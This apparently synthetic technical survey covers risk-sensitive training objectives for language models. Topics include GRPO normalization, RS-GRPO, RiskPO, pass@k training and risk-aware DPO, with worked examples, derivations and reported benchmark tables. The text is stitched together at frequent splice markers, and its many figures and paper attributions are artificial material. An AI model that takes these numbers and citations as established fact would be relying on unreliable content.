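These gains do not show that the bias caused GRPO's weaker results. HA-DW puts more emphasis on rare successes, which could help even if the original estimates were exact. The 4B model still scored 47.8% to 48.1% when a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 replaced the running estimate, so tracking the model's accuracy accounts for less than half of the improvement.

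### Removing the division

Few experiments change only the division by σ. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so improving one could not affect another. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from larger steps, because σ never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it makes GRPO's update at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate.

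Gao and colleagues tested the division on a language model with 9 billion parameters. One task was to match the distribution of human answers to opinion-survey questions. With groups of two, the squared error was 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it, a difference they regard as negligible. With groups of four, the errors were 0.207 and 0.181. The untrained model's error was about 0.20, so training in groups of four improved the match slightly, but only without the division. In a separate task with four options and a diversity bonus, they calculated how often the trained policy should choose the best option. With groups of four, the division lowered this predicted share from 0.875 to 0.686, close to the 0.695 measured in the model trained with the division. With groups of six, the division barely changed the prediction. Because both tasks reward properties of the whole group, the results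 are weak evidence about ordinary mathematics or safety rewards.

The main argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation is that it speeds up training. Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret it as an adaptive step size. If one parameter (the log-odds of success) controls a prompt's success rate p, the gradient of p is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is 0.0099, so training without the division is very slow. In a very large group, the division raises the gradient to 0.099. For separate prompts with no KL penalty, the division changes how quickly training reaches the optimum but not where the optimum is.

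Dividing by the group's standard deviation also reduces the need for tuning. A reward model's units are often arbitrary, and without the division, doubling every reward doubles the update and halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. The division also bounds the advantages, which helps keep training stable. In the example where a bold answer scores −300 when it fails, a single failure in a group of eight would have an advantage of about −263 without the division, large enough to dominate a whole batch.

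With 0/1 rewards, all failures score the same, so dividing by the group's standard deviation loses no information about severity. The choice of whether to divide mainly affects how much weight prompts of different difficulty get. When rewards are graded and a very low score signals serious harm, the division removes the information about severity that a risk-averse trainer needs. One compromise is to subtract the group mean and divide by a standard deviation estimated over many earlier batches. This keeps the rewards in manageable units, and a failure 100 times as severe still gets an advantage 100 times as large. The trainer then has to control the size of the updates another way, such as by limiting the gradient norm.

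## Replacing the GRPO advantage with a risk-sensitive one

GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, so a trainer can estimate a risk functional from the group and use its gradient weights as the advantages. The rest of the training loop can stay the same, except for the division by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the new advantages. RS-GRPO and non-linear GRPO apply the risk functional to the responses to one prompt, and RiskPO applies it to the combined score of several questions.

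### RS-GRPO

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* introduces RS-GRPO, which uses the gradient weight of exponential utility. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (1/λ) (exp(λr_i) / (group mean of exp(λr)) − 1),

with no division by the standard deviation.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct and λ = 2. Then exp(λr) is 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the group mean is 2.60. A correct answer gets an advantage of (7.39/2.60 − 1)/2 = 0.92 and a wrong one gets (1/2.60 − 1)/2 = −0.31. Without the risk adjustment, subtracting the group mean from the rewards would give 0.75 and −0.25, so RS-GRPO multiplies both advantages by 1.23 in this example.

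With 0/1 rewards, the method multiplies both advantages by the same factor, which depends only on the share of correct answers. The table lists this factor for groups of eight, along with the factors for two alternatives, dividing by the standard deviation and training directly on pass@4.

| Correct answers out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-GRPO, λ = 2 | 1.78 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
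| RS-GRPO, λ = 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Pass@4 | 2.68 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Division by standard deviation (GRPO) | 3.02 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 3.02 |

RS-GRPO gives more weight to hard prompts, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. In very large groups, the sum of the absolute advantages is greatest at a success rate of 1/(1 + exp(λ/2)). This rate is 0.5 as λ approaches 0, 0.27 at λ = 2 and 0.02 at λ = 8. But a larger λ also shrinks the advantages. At λ = 8, a prompt with one correct answer in eight gets no more weight than it would without risk adjustment, and all other prompts get less. Groups with no correct answer still produce no signal, and the published implementation discards them, as DAPO does.

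### What a later division cancels

In the example with two correct answers, the advantage of a correct answer is −3 times that of a wrong one, in both RS-GRPO and plain GRPO. Dividing either pair of advantages by its standard deviation gives 1.73 and −0.58, the ordinary GRPO advantages, so λ has no effect. A team that computes exponential-utility weights for 0/1 rewards and passes them to a standard GRPO trainer would be running ordinary GRPO.

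With graded rewards, dividing each set of advantages by its standard deviation removes only part of the risk attitude. The table shows the advantages after this division for the earlier batch of eight rewards.

| Reward | Ordinary GRPO | λ = 1, then division | λ = −1, then division |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −1.98 | −0.85 | −2.60 |
| −0.8 | −0.89 | −0.77 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.27 | −0.61 | 0.30 |
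| 0.5 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 2.6 | 1.43 | 2.38 | 0.54 |

The update still concentrates on the best response when λ is positive and on the worst when λ is negative. But the division removes the differences in scale between prompts and restores GRPO's limit of 2.65 on any advantage in a group of eight responses.

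### Non-linear GRPO

Non-linear GRPO (Takakura et al.) replaces each response's reward with the objective's first variation, the rate at which the objective would change if that response became more likely. It works for any functional of the policy that has a first variation. The trainer estimates the first variation from the sampled group.

For the mean, the first variation is just the reward. For exponential utility it is the RS-GRPO weight, and for CVaR it is −(η − r)₊/α, both up to a constant. The functional that Takakura and colleagues study most closely is the expected reward of the best of N samples, which matters when a system generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Its first variation is

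−∫ N C(t)^(N−1) dt, with t running from r(y) to the maximum reward,

where C(t) is the share of responses with rewards at or below t.

In the batch of eight with N = 4, C is 7/8 between the two highest rewards, 1.8 and 2.6, so the weights of those two responses differ by 0.8 × 4 × (7/8)³ = 2.14. Repeating this for each gap and subtracting the mean gives weights of 2.90, 0.76, −0.09, −0.48, −0.68, −0.76, −0.82 and −0.83, from the best response to the worst. These are close to the exponential-utility weights at λ = 1, which run from 2.72 to −0.97.

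The practical version of the algorithm then divides the advantage by the standard deviation. With a single 0/1 reward, it reduces to ordinary GRPO, whether it uses exponential utility or best-of-N. Takakura and colleagues avoid this case in their experiments by combining two graded rewards.

One example shows why training for best-of-N can produce a very different policy from ordinary training, which maximizes the average reward of a single sample. A response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y² and another's is 1 − (1 − y)², so the first user prefers 0 and the second prefers 1. Ordinary training leads the policy to always answer 0.5, which gives both users 0.75. If each user instead picks the better of two samples, the best policy spreads its answers evenly over the whole interval, and the average reward is 0.83. But a user who receives only one sample from that policy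 gets 0.67 on average, less than the 0.75 from ordinary training.

Their language-model experiments follow the same pattern. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with one reward for responses near 50 tokens and another for responses near 150. Ordinary GRPO produced medium-length responses, while training for best-of-N produced both short and long ones. They also trained a 7B Alpaca model for helpfulness and harmlessness, using 4B reward models for training and larger ones for evaluation. The new method achieved better combinations of the two scores than ordinary training when the system chose the best of four responses, but it had no advantage when the system returned a single response.

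The convergence guarantee is weaker for sampled groups than for exact updates. It includes an error term that depends on how well the group represents the policy, and the bound on this error shrinks as 1/G, where G is the group size. For best-of-4 with groups of eight and rewards between 0 and 1, the squared error can never exceed 16, but the bound on it is 18, so the theory is uninformative for the group size used in the experiments. The method still worked on the length task, even for best-of-16 with groups of eight.

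Takakura and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a softer version of it, not CVaR or exponential utility.

### Training directly on pass@k

For 0/1 rewards, the expected best of k samples is pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for a prompt with success rate p. Its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. This factor is larger than RS-GRPO's on hard prompts but close to zero on easy ones. When seven of eight answers are correct, the factor is 0.01 for pass@4 and 0.48 for RS-GRPO at λ = 2. Direct pass@k training therefore does little to raise the success rate on prompts the model already usually answers correctly, which could hold back pass@1.

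*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* compares RS-GRPO with three methods of this kind, all from 2025. Mahdavi and colleagues multiply the centered advantages by the pass@k factor. Chen and colleagues estimate the success rate of subsets of k responses and normalize the result. Walder and Karkhanis set each response's advantage to the average amount by which it raises the best score in a subset of k. With two correct responses in eight and k = 4, a correct response raises a subset's best score when the other three are all wrong. This happens in 20 of the 35 subsets that contain it, so its advantage is 0.57, while a wrong response's advantage is 0.

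The comparison used groups of 16 and no KL penalty, with λ = 2 for RS-GRPO and k = 4 for the other methods. The table shows average percentages on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models trained on the DeepMath-103K dataset.

| Method | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
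| RS-GRPO | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 | 36.6 | not reported | not reported |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 over GRPO by 4.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. Pass@1 was almost unchanged on the smaller model and rose by 2.0 points on the larger one. Two of the direct methods matched or beat RS-GRPO on pass@32 for the 7B model but had lower pass@1. Training the 7B model on another dataset, DAPO-17K, gave the same pattern. RS-GRPO scored 26.4% on pass@1 and 44.5% on pass@32, compared with 24.4% and 45.8% for Chen and colleagues' method.

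These results show a trade-off, and λ and k affect where each method falls on it. The paper uses λ = 2 and k = 4 so that both kinds of method put the most total weight on prompts with success rates of about 0.2. The weight for RS-GRPO peaks at 0.27, so the direct methods emphasized hard prompts somewhat more. The results are also noisy because five of the six benchmarks contain only 30 or 40 problems each, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs.

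Walder and Karkhanis's method did worst. The paper attributes this to the lack of negative advantages and reports that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly. If no sampled answer gets a negative advantage, training tends to reinforce whatever the model samples. Subtracting a baseline would restore the negative advantages without changing the expected gradient, so this result is not evidence against the pass@k objective itself.

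### Where RS-GRPO helps and where it fails

RS-GRPO also improved on GRPO for other models. With Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, pass@1 rose from 27.7% to 30.3% and pass@32 from 48.1% to 53.1%. A harder test is whether training expands the set of problems a model can solve. If the untrained model solves as many problems given enough attempts, training has mainly made existing solutions more likely.

With up to 1,024 attempts and λ = 8, RS-GRPO outperformed the untrained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Ordinary GRPO fell below all three once the number of attempts exceeded 256. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the untrained model when given many attempts. On Llama, it already fell short at 32 attempts with λ = 2, scoring 83.8% on MATH500, compared with 89.6% for the untrained model and 78.4% for GRPO.

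A problem-by-problem comparison of the 7B models trained with RS-GRPO and GRPO, using five benchmarks and 1,024 attempts per problem, suggests where the gains come from. On 8% of problems, the GRPO model never found the answer and the RS-GRPO model found it in up to 40% of attempts, while the reverse happened on 3%. The RS-GRPO model was less reliable on some easy problems. On 3% of problems, the GRPO model was always right and the RS-GRPO model was right in 60% to 100% of attempts, while the reverse happened on 1%. One would expect this trade-off from moving weight toward hard prompts.

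The paper also tested λ = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on both Qwen2.5-Math models. As λ increased, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly. Pass@32 improved by about 5 points over λ = 0. Pass@1 stayed roughly level, apart from a gain of 1 to 2 points for the 7B model at λ = 2. Lowering λ during training, switching to the mean partway through, and using a larger λ for harder prompts all failed to beat a fixed λ = 2 on pass@1.

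Smaller advantages partly explain the slower growth. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, the advantages at λ = 8 are about a third of those at λ = 2. Some optimizers rescale gradients and would offset part of this difference, but separating the strength of the risk preference from the speed of training would require a comparison at equal update sizes.

### Escaping a merely decent answer

The paper's main theoretical argument for risk seeking is that ordinary training can get stuck on a decent answer. Suppose a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer gives a useless answer (reward 0) 30% of the time, a decent one (0.6) 69% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. A small gradient step on the mean reward makes the excellent answer less likely, because the decent answer is also better than average and the policy samples it far more often. At λ = 8, the excellent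 answer's advantage is 3.15 and the decent answer's is only 0.01, so a small step makes the excellent answer more likely. At λ = 2 or 4, the excellent answer still becomes less likely.

An experiment with 100 possible actions shows the same effect over a full training run. The policy started near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 unless λ was 4 or more, in which case it found the best action.

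This argument does not apply to the mathematics experiments, because it requires an answer whose reward lies between the worst and the best, and those experiments used only rewards of 0 and 1. With two reward values and a separate parameter for each answer, a gradient step on the mean reward always raises the total probability of correct answers. RS-GRPO's gains in mathematics must therefore come from how it weights different prompts. The argument is more relevant to reward models, which give graded scores.

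### RiskPO

Ren and colleagues use a different remedy for 0/1 rewards, which have too few values for a useful tail measure within one prompt. Their method, RiskPO, groups questions into bundles and applies the risk functional to the number of correct answers in a bundle. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws five questions and samples ten answers to each.
2. It shuffles the answers to each question and forms ten bundles, each with one answer per question. A bundle's score R is between 0 and 5.
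3. Two running estimates track the 0.2-quantile η_1 and the 0.8-quantile η_2 of the bundle scores.
4. Every answer in a bundle gets the same advantage, and a clipped policy update follows.

The objective adds up the scores below η_2, with extra weight ω on those below η_1, and ignores any improvement above η_2. The advantage is

A = −(η_2 − max(R, η_1))₊ − (1 + ω)(η_1 − R)₊.

If the model answers half of all questions correctly, the thresholds settle at η_1 = 2 and η_2 = 3. With the published setting of ω = 0.5, bundles with scores of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −4, −2.5 and −1, and all higher scores get 0. An extra correct answer therefore raises the advantage by 1.5 when the score is 0 or 1, by 1 when it is 2, and not at all when it is higher.

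Ren and colleagues intend this to strengthen the training signal from hard questions, but random bundling prevents that on average. Suppose the model's success rate is 0.3 on half of the questions and 0.7 on the other half. The benefit of a correct answer depends on the other four answers in its bundle, and with random bundles their scores are unrelated to the question's difficulty. For both kinds of question, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the expected advantage by 0.84, so the expected update is 0.84 times the ordinary gradient of mean reward.

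The same is true of any risk functional applied to randomly formed bundles. When the trainer draws questions independently, the distribution of bundle scores depends only on the model's average accuracy, so the gradient of any functional of that distribution is a multiple of the ordinary gradient. Bundling questions of similar difficulty would change this. In the example, the thresholds would move to 1 and 4, and the factor would be 1.11 for the harder questions and 0.76 for the easier ones.

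Bundling provides an update when all ten answers to a question are wrong, whereas GRPO provides none. The advantages of those answers differ only because of noise from the other questions, but their average is negative, so the update discourages all ten. Ordinary training could do the same with a fixed baseline instead of the group mean.

### RiskPO's results

For their main test, Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without a KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 percentages for three of the six benchmarks and the average across all six.

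| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 13.3 | 59.8 | 28.28 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 79.2 | 40.41 |
| Dr. GRPO | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.4 | 39.97 |
| DAPO | 30.0 | 26.6 | 78.2 | 43.87 |
| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 81.8 | 46.65 |

RiskPO's average is 2.78 points above DAPO's. Of that lead, 1.67 points come from a total of three more correct answers on the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 questions each.

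The differences were smaller elsewhere. On the MATH test set, GRPO scored 54.3%, DAPO 55.2% and RiskPO 56.2%. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, the scores were 25.8%, 26.2% and 26.8%. RiskPO's lead over GRPO grew when the models had 8 or 16 attempts at each problem.

Ren and colleagues also compared different settings by their average score on MATH and GSM8K. The full method scored 68.25%, compared with 66.55% for GRPO. Removing the extra weight on the lowest bundles (ω = 0) gave 67.20%, and doubling it (ω = 1) gave 67.85%. Bundles of two questions scored 67.20% and bundles of ten scored 66.65%. Without bundling, the score was 65.80%, but this version is not risk-averse, because the two thresholds settle at 0 and 1 when overall accuracy is between 20% and 80%. A wrong answer then gets −1 and a correct one 0, which in expectation is also ordinary mean-reward training.

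Risk aversion may therefore contribute little to RiskPO's gains. The method also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, changes the size of the updates and clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's ratio. A useful control would keep these changes and use the plain sum of the scores as the reward.

### Does risk seeking or risk aversion improve exploration?

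The RS-GRPO paper credits its gains to risk seeking and the RiskPO paper to risk aversion, but the two methods apply risk to different distributions. RS-GRPO is risk-seeking over the responses to one prompt. This shifts weight in the expected update toward prompts with low success rates, as a risk-averse objective over prompts would. RiskPO is risk-averse over the scores of bundles of questions. This is meant to shift weight in the same direction, but RiskPO's expected update doesn't do so because random bundling gives hard and easy questions the same average weight.

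The entropy analysis by Ren and colleagues helps explain why this shift could preserve exploration. They show that, for a small step of a standard kind, the change in a policy's entropy on one prompt is approximately

−(step size) × covariance of log π and the advantage.

Entropy falls when the responses with high advantages are already likely, and rises when they are unlikely. With 0/1 rewards, the direction depends on whether correct answers have higher log-probabilities on average than wrong ones. Training on an easy prompt usually concentrates the policy further, while training on a prompt where the policy strongly favors a wrong answer spreads it out. Moving weight toward hard prompts should therefore slow the loss of entropy. Consistent with this, entropy in the RS-GRPO experiments was lowest at λ = 0, although it did not rise steadily with λ.

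Ren and colleagues use the formula to argue that RiskPO preserves more entropy than mean-reward training. Their proof assumes that the model is especially confident in both its best and its worst responses to a given question. To support this, they show that the model is more confident on questions with very high or very low success rates. This evidence compares different questions, so it does not establish that the assumption holds among responses to one question.

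The RiskPO paper also tests a risk-seeking version of the method, which gives extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. Its entropy fell sharply, while the risk-averse version's entropy settled at about 0.2. The risk-seeking version was ahead on MATH for the first 50 steps, but then improved only from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56%. With random bundles, both versions follow the ordinary gradient in expectation, so the difference must come from something else, such as step size, sampling noise, clipping or chance variation between runs.

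A similar problem affects the report that RiskPO and GRPO had almost identical mean rewards during training but RiskPO scored better on measures of the lower tail. If those measures used randomly formed bundles, the same mean accuracy would imply the same tail. They may have used another distribution, such as success rates per question, and the result would then be evidence that RiskPO does better on hard questions.

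### Risk-averse GRPO for safety

Little published evidence shows whether GRPO with a risk-averse objective reduces harmful outputs. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues use risk-conditioned training, which samples several responses per prompt and optimizes CVaR within each prompt. But they name REINFORCE and PPO, not GRPO, as ways to implement the update. RS-GRPO's experiments use only positive λ, and RiskPO's experiments measure performance on mathematics, code and geometry.

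The earlier example of a cautious answer and a bold one that sometimes scores −300 suggests that the RS-GRPO formula could work with negative λ. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO gives the bold answer an average advantage of about +0.17, so training favors it. With λ = −1 and no division by the standard deviation, that average is −0.33, so training favors the cautious answer. Dividing by the standard deviation afterward would bring the average back to +0.16, and training would favor the bold answer again.

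If the safety reward is either 0 for a harmful response or 1 for a safe one, negative λ would concentrate training on removing rare failures from prompts that are already mostly safe. At λ = −2 and in very large groups, a prompt with 99% safe responses gets a factor of 3.0, while one with 10% safe responses gets 0.47. Positive λ would concentrate training on prompts where most responses are harmful. With groups of eight, 92% of those for the 99%-safe prompt would contain no harmful response and so produce no signal, whether λ is negative or positive. Removing such rare failures requires larger groups or a way to find prompts on which they are more common.

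## What DPO does with rater disagreement, and token-level risk in its loss

DPO trains only on records of which of two responses a person preferred, so a risk-averse version can use only the information in those records.

### What a vote records

Let u be the gap in implicit reward between responses B and A:

u = β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)].

If a share q of raters prefers B, the average DPO loss for the pair is

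−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u).

This is smallest when σ(u) = q, which means u = log(q/(1 − q)). In the earlier example, four of five raters prefer B, so the fitted gap is log 4, about 1.39. The gap depends only on how often B wins, as does the Borda count that an ordinary reward model recovers, so it is the same whether the fifth rater mildly dislikes B or sees serious harm in it.

If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the fitted policy produces B more often than A by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1. With a small β, an objection from one rater in five hardly affects what the policy writes.

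Votes carry slightly more information when people with mild preferences sometimes pick the response they rate lower. Suppose each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own ratings. The four raters who score B at 5 and A at 4 then pick B 73% of the time. The table shows the effect of lowering the fifth rater's score for B while keeping their score for A at 4.

| Fifth rater's score for B | Share of votes for B | Fitted gap | Gap in mean ratings |
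|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| −20 | 58.5% | 0.34 | −4.0 |

The fitted gap cannot fall below 0.34, because the fifth rater can do no more than vote against B every time.

DPO keeps more of the spread across responses. If each response has one fixed reward and votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit rewards recover the true reward gaps between responses. Severe failures are still hard to measure. In the four-response example, the harmful reply has a reward of −3 and beats the useless one in 4.7% of comparisons. With a reward of −10, it would win about once in 22,000, so a few hundred comparisons could not distinguish −10 from −20.

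Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their votes contain no information about how rewards vary across prompts. For example, adding 4 points to every reward for one prompt would not change any votes. A tail measure across prompts therefore also needs some absolute score.

Changing the DPO loss can make training more cautious about contested pairs, but recovering how strongly the minority objected requires extra data, such as numerical ratings.

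### Which risk objectives fit DPO's substitution

DPO's substitution works because the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) determines the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, and this constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The results below about other objectives are derived from the optimal policies given earlier, not taken from a published paper.

If the KL penalty is inside a CVaR, the optimal policy is the ordinary π*. The substitution works, but it produces the ordinary DPO loss at every α.

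With the penalty outside, the optimal policy satisfies

log(π/π_ref) = −(η − r)₊/(αβ) − log Z,

where Z is a constant for the prompt. All responses with rewards above η have the same log-ratio. In the four-response example with β = 1 and α = 0.25, that value is 0.68 for both the decent reply and the excellent one, although raters would prefer the excellent one 73% of the time. The policy no longer contains the reward gap between them. Below η, the gap is αβ times the difference in log-ratios. Applying that relation to every pair would just be DPO with a smaller KL coefficient, which is risk-neutral.

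A trainer could still use preference pairs for CVaR training in two stages. Ordinary DPO would first produce implicit rewards, which differ from the true rewards by a constant for each prompt. The constant shifts η by the same amount, so it does not affect a CVaR computed within one prompt. PPO or GRPO could then train on those rewards, but the policy would have to generate responses.

For exponential utility with the penalty outside, let ℓ be a response's log-ratio. The optimality condition is ℓ + c = exp(λr)/(λβM), where M is the policy's average of exp(λr) and c is a constant for the prompt. Solving for the reward and subtracting gives

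r_1 − r_2 = (1/λ) log[(ℓ_1 + c)/(ℓ_2 + c)].

M cancels, but c does not. In the example with λ = −1 and β = 1, c is −1.40, and the log-ratios are 1.04 for the excellent reply and 0.42 for the decent one. The formula gives the correct gap of 1 with these values, but it would give 0.50 if c were −2.

The value of c follows from averaging the optimality condition over the policy's responses. The average of ℓ is the KL divergence and the average of exp(λr) is M, so c = 1/(λβ) − KL. The reward gap becomes

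r_1 − r_2 = (1/λ) log[(1 + λβ(ℓ_1 − KL))/(1 + λβ(ℓ_2 − KL))],

where KL is the divergence for that prompt. As λ approaches 0, this reduces to DPO's formula. A loss built on it would need an estimate of the KL divergence for every prompt, which normally means sampling from the policy. For negative λ it would also fail whenever a log-ratio exceeded the KL divergence by 1/(|λ|β) or more, because the logarithm would then be undefined.

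DPO can optimize a fixed increasing transformation g of each response's reward if the labels follow the transformed rewards, as when a trainer draws the winner with probability σ(g(r_1) − g(r_2)). The optimal log-ratio is g(r)/β minus a constant, which cancels between two responses, so β times the difference in their log-ratios is g(r_1) − g(r_2). Labeling by certainty equivalents of several ratings works for the same reason. Raw votes follow r_1 − r_2 instead, and unless g is linear, the constant does not cancel when one converts the log-ratios back to r. With g(r) = min(r, 1), for example, the trainer needs to know which responses score above 1 and cannot learn that from votes within a prompt.

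### Nested and static risk

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Ra-DPO, which uses a nested risk measure to apply a risk functional at every token. The functionals discussed so far are static, meaning they summarize the distribution of the total reward once. A nested measure works backward from the end of the process, applying the functional at each step to the values of the possible next states.

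Static and nested CVaR can disagree even when the total rewards have identical distributions. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two policies in a three-step random environment. People who compared finished runs would have no reason to prefer either policy. At α = 0.2, both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. The rewards printed for the example repeat one entry and omit another, and they do not reproduce these values.

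In a simpler example, an environment moves at random to one of two equally likely states, and the run then either fails with reward 0 or succeeds with reward 1. Both policies fail 10% of the time overall.

| Policy | Failure rate, first state | Failure rate, second state | Static CVaR, α = 0.2 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 20% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |

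Under policy B, failures make up the entire worst fifth of outcomes in the first state, so that state has a value of 0. The process enters this state half the time, so the state also makes up the entire worst fifth at the earlier step, and the nested CVaR is 0. The nested measure penalizes situations that are dangerous once reached, even if the overall failure rate is no higher. For exponential utility with a fixed λ and no discounting, nested and static risk are equal, because applying the functional in stages gives the same result as applying it once.

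Preferences between complete runs do not show how much each step contributed to the reward, so Zhao and colleagues include the whole history in the state and apply the recursion to the total reward. They prove that this matches the step-by-step version when the total is a sum of step rewards. Their learning guarantee for nested risk weakens as the rarest reachable states become less likely, and they show that this dependence is unavoidable in some cases. Their experiments use a small artificial environment and a simulated running robot, not language models.

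### How Ra-DPO builds its loss

Zhang and colleagues treat each token as a decision. The state s_t consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token z. The derivation has four steps, written here with F for the risk functional:

1. Under the reference policy, each possible next token gets a value Q(s, z), which comes from applying F recursively to the values of later states.
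2. At each state, the policy maximizes the average of Q(s, z), minus a risk-adjusted baseline and β times the KL divergence between the next-token distributions. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(z|s) exp(Q(s, z)/β).
3. Solving for Q gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the state. The baseline contains the same constant, which cancels because F rises by exactly the amount added to every outcome.
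4. The differences between Q and the baseline, added over a response, replace its reward in the Bradley–Terry model.

Cancellation at every token avoids the uncanceled constants that arise with whole-response objectives. The resulting loss is

−log σ(u − δ), with δ = β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)],

where u is DPO's implicit-reward gap between the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. The new quantity is the sequential risk ratio,

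D(y) = Σ_t F(log[π_ref(z|s_t)/π(z|s_t)]), with z drawn from π_ref.

The networks already output a probability for every possible next token, so computing D requires no sampling. Setting δ to zero gives DPO. If F is the mean, D is the KL divergence from π_ref to π summed over the tokens, and the loss is the token-level DPO (TDPO) loss that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024.

This first version, Ra-DPO1, lowers its loss partly by reducing D along the rejected response and partly by increasing D along the preferred one, so it can encourage drift on preferred text. Ra-DPO2 removes that incentive by treating D(y_w) as a constant when computing gradients, and it also multiplies δ by a weight w. Zhang and colleagues made this change to stabilize training.

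### A sign error changes the risk attitude

One step of the derivation holds for the mean but not for other risk functionals. The algebra gives −F(log[π/π_ref]), but the paper replaces it with F(log[π_ref/π]), which moves the minus sign inside F. When F is CVaR, this swaps the worst outcomes for the best ones.

The running example shows the size of the difference if we treat its four replies as four possible next tokens and use the ordinary optimum at β = 1. TDPO's term, the mean of log(π_ref/π) under the reference policy, is then 0.50. With CVaR over the lowest quarter, the derivation gives 2.00, but the printed loss gives −0.60.

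The paper also defines CVaR inconsistently. The theory assumes that CVaR averages the lowest outcomes, but the appendix defines it as an average of the highest, with a setting of 0.99 selecting the top 1%. The sign error therefore turns a risk-averse objective into a risk-seeking loss under the theory's definition, and a risk-seeking objective into a risk-averse loss under the appendix's.

This affects how to interpret the experiments, which used settings from 0.95 to 0.99. In the four-token example, the term is 3.80 if 0.99 means averaging the top 1%. If it means keeping the lowest 99%, the term is 0.47, almost the same as TDPO's. Zhang and colleagues released their code, so a reader could check which version they ran.

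The exponential version has two further problems. Its printed definition falls when every outcome rises by the same amount, which violates the property that step 3 needs. The derivation also moves β outside F, which is valid for CVaR but changes the strength of exponential utility. At the published β of 0.1, risk parameters of 5, 7 and 9 applied to log-ratios are equivalent to 50, 70 and 90 applied to rewards.

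### Risk from the policy's own tokens

Zhao and colleagues apply nested risk to random events in the environment and assume deterministic policies. In text generation, the policy is random and the environment is deterministic, because each token fixes the next state. Ra-DPO's printed recursion applies the risk functional F to the value of that next state. Since this value isn't random, F returns it unchanged, and the recursion, taken literally, is risk-neutral. Risk enters only later, when the derivation applies F to the next token drawn from the reference policy.

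A consistent version would define a state's value by applying F to the values of the tokens the reference policy might choose next. Suppose the first token opens either a bold answer or a cautious one, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. The cautious answer always earns 0.8. If the reference policy continues the bold answer, that answer earns 2 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. The table gives the fitted policies at β = 1, with the sign corrected.

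| Functional applied to the next token | Value of the bold opening | Probability of the bold opening |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, λ = 1/β = 1 | 1.90 | 75% |
| Mean | 1.50 | 67% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0 | 31% |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1 | −0.76 | 17% |

The first row is ordinary DPO, because at λ = 1/β the added term is the logarithm of the sum of the policy's next-token probabilities over all tokens, which is log 1 = 0. The second row is TDPO's first version, so replacing DPO with TDPO already makes the policy somewhat more cautious about openings.

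In all four rows, the harmful continuation follows the bold opening about once in 1,300 times, because training on the later token has nearly removed it. CVaR still avoids the opening because the reference policy would fail after it 10% of the time. This caution is a drawback if the trained policy can reliably continue well. It may help if training leaves the later failure in place, for instance because the network has limited capacity.

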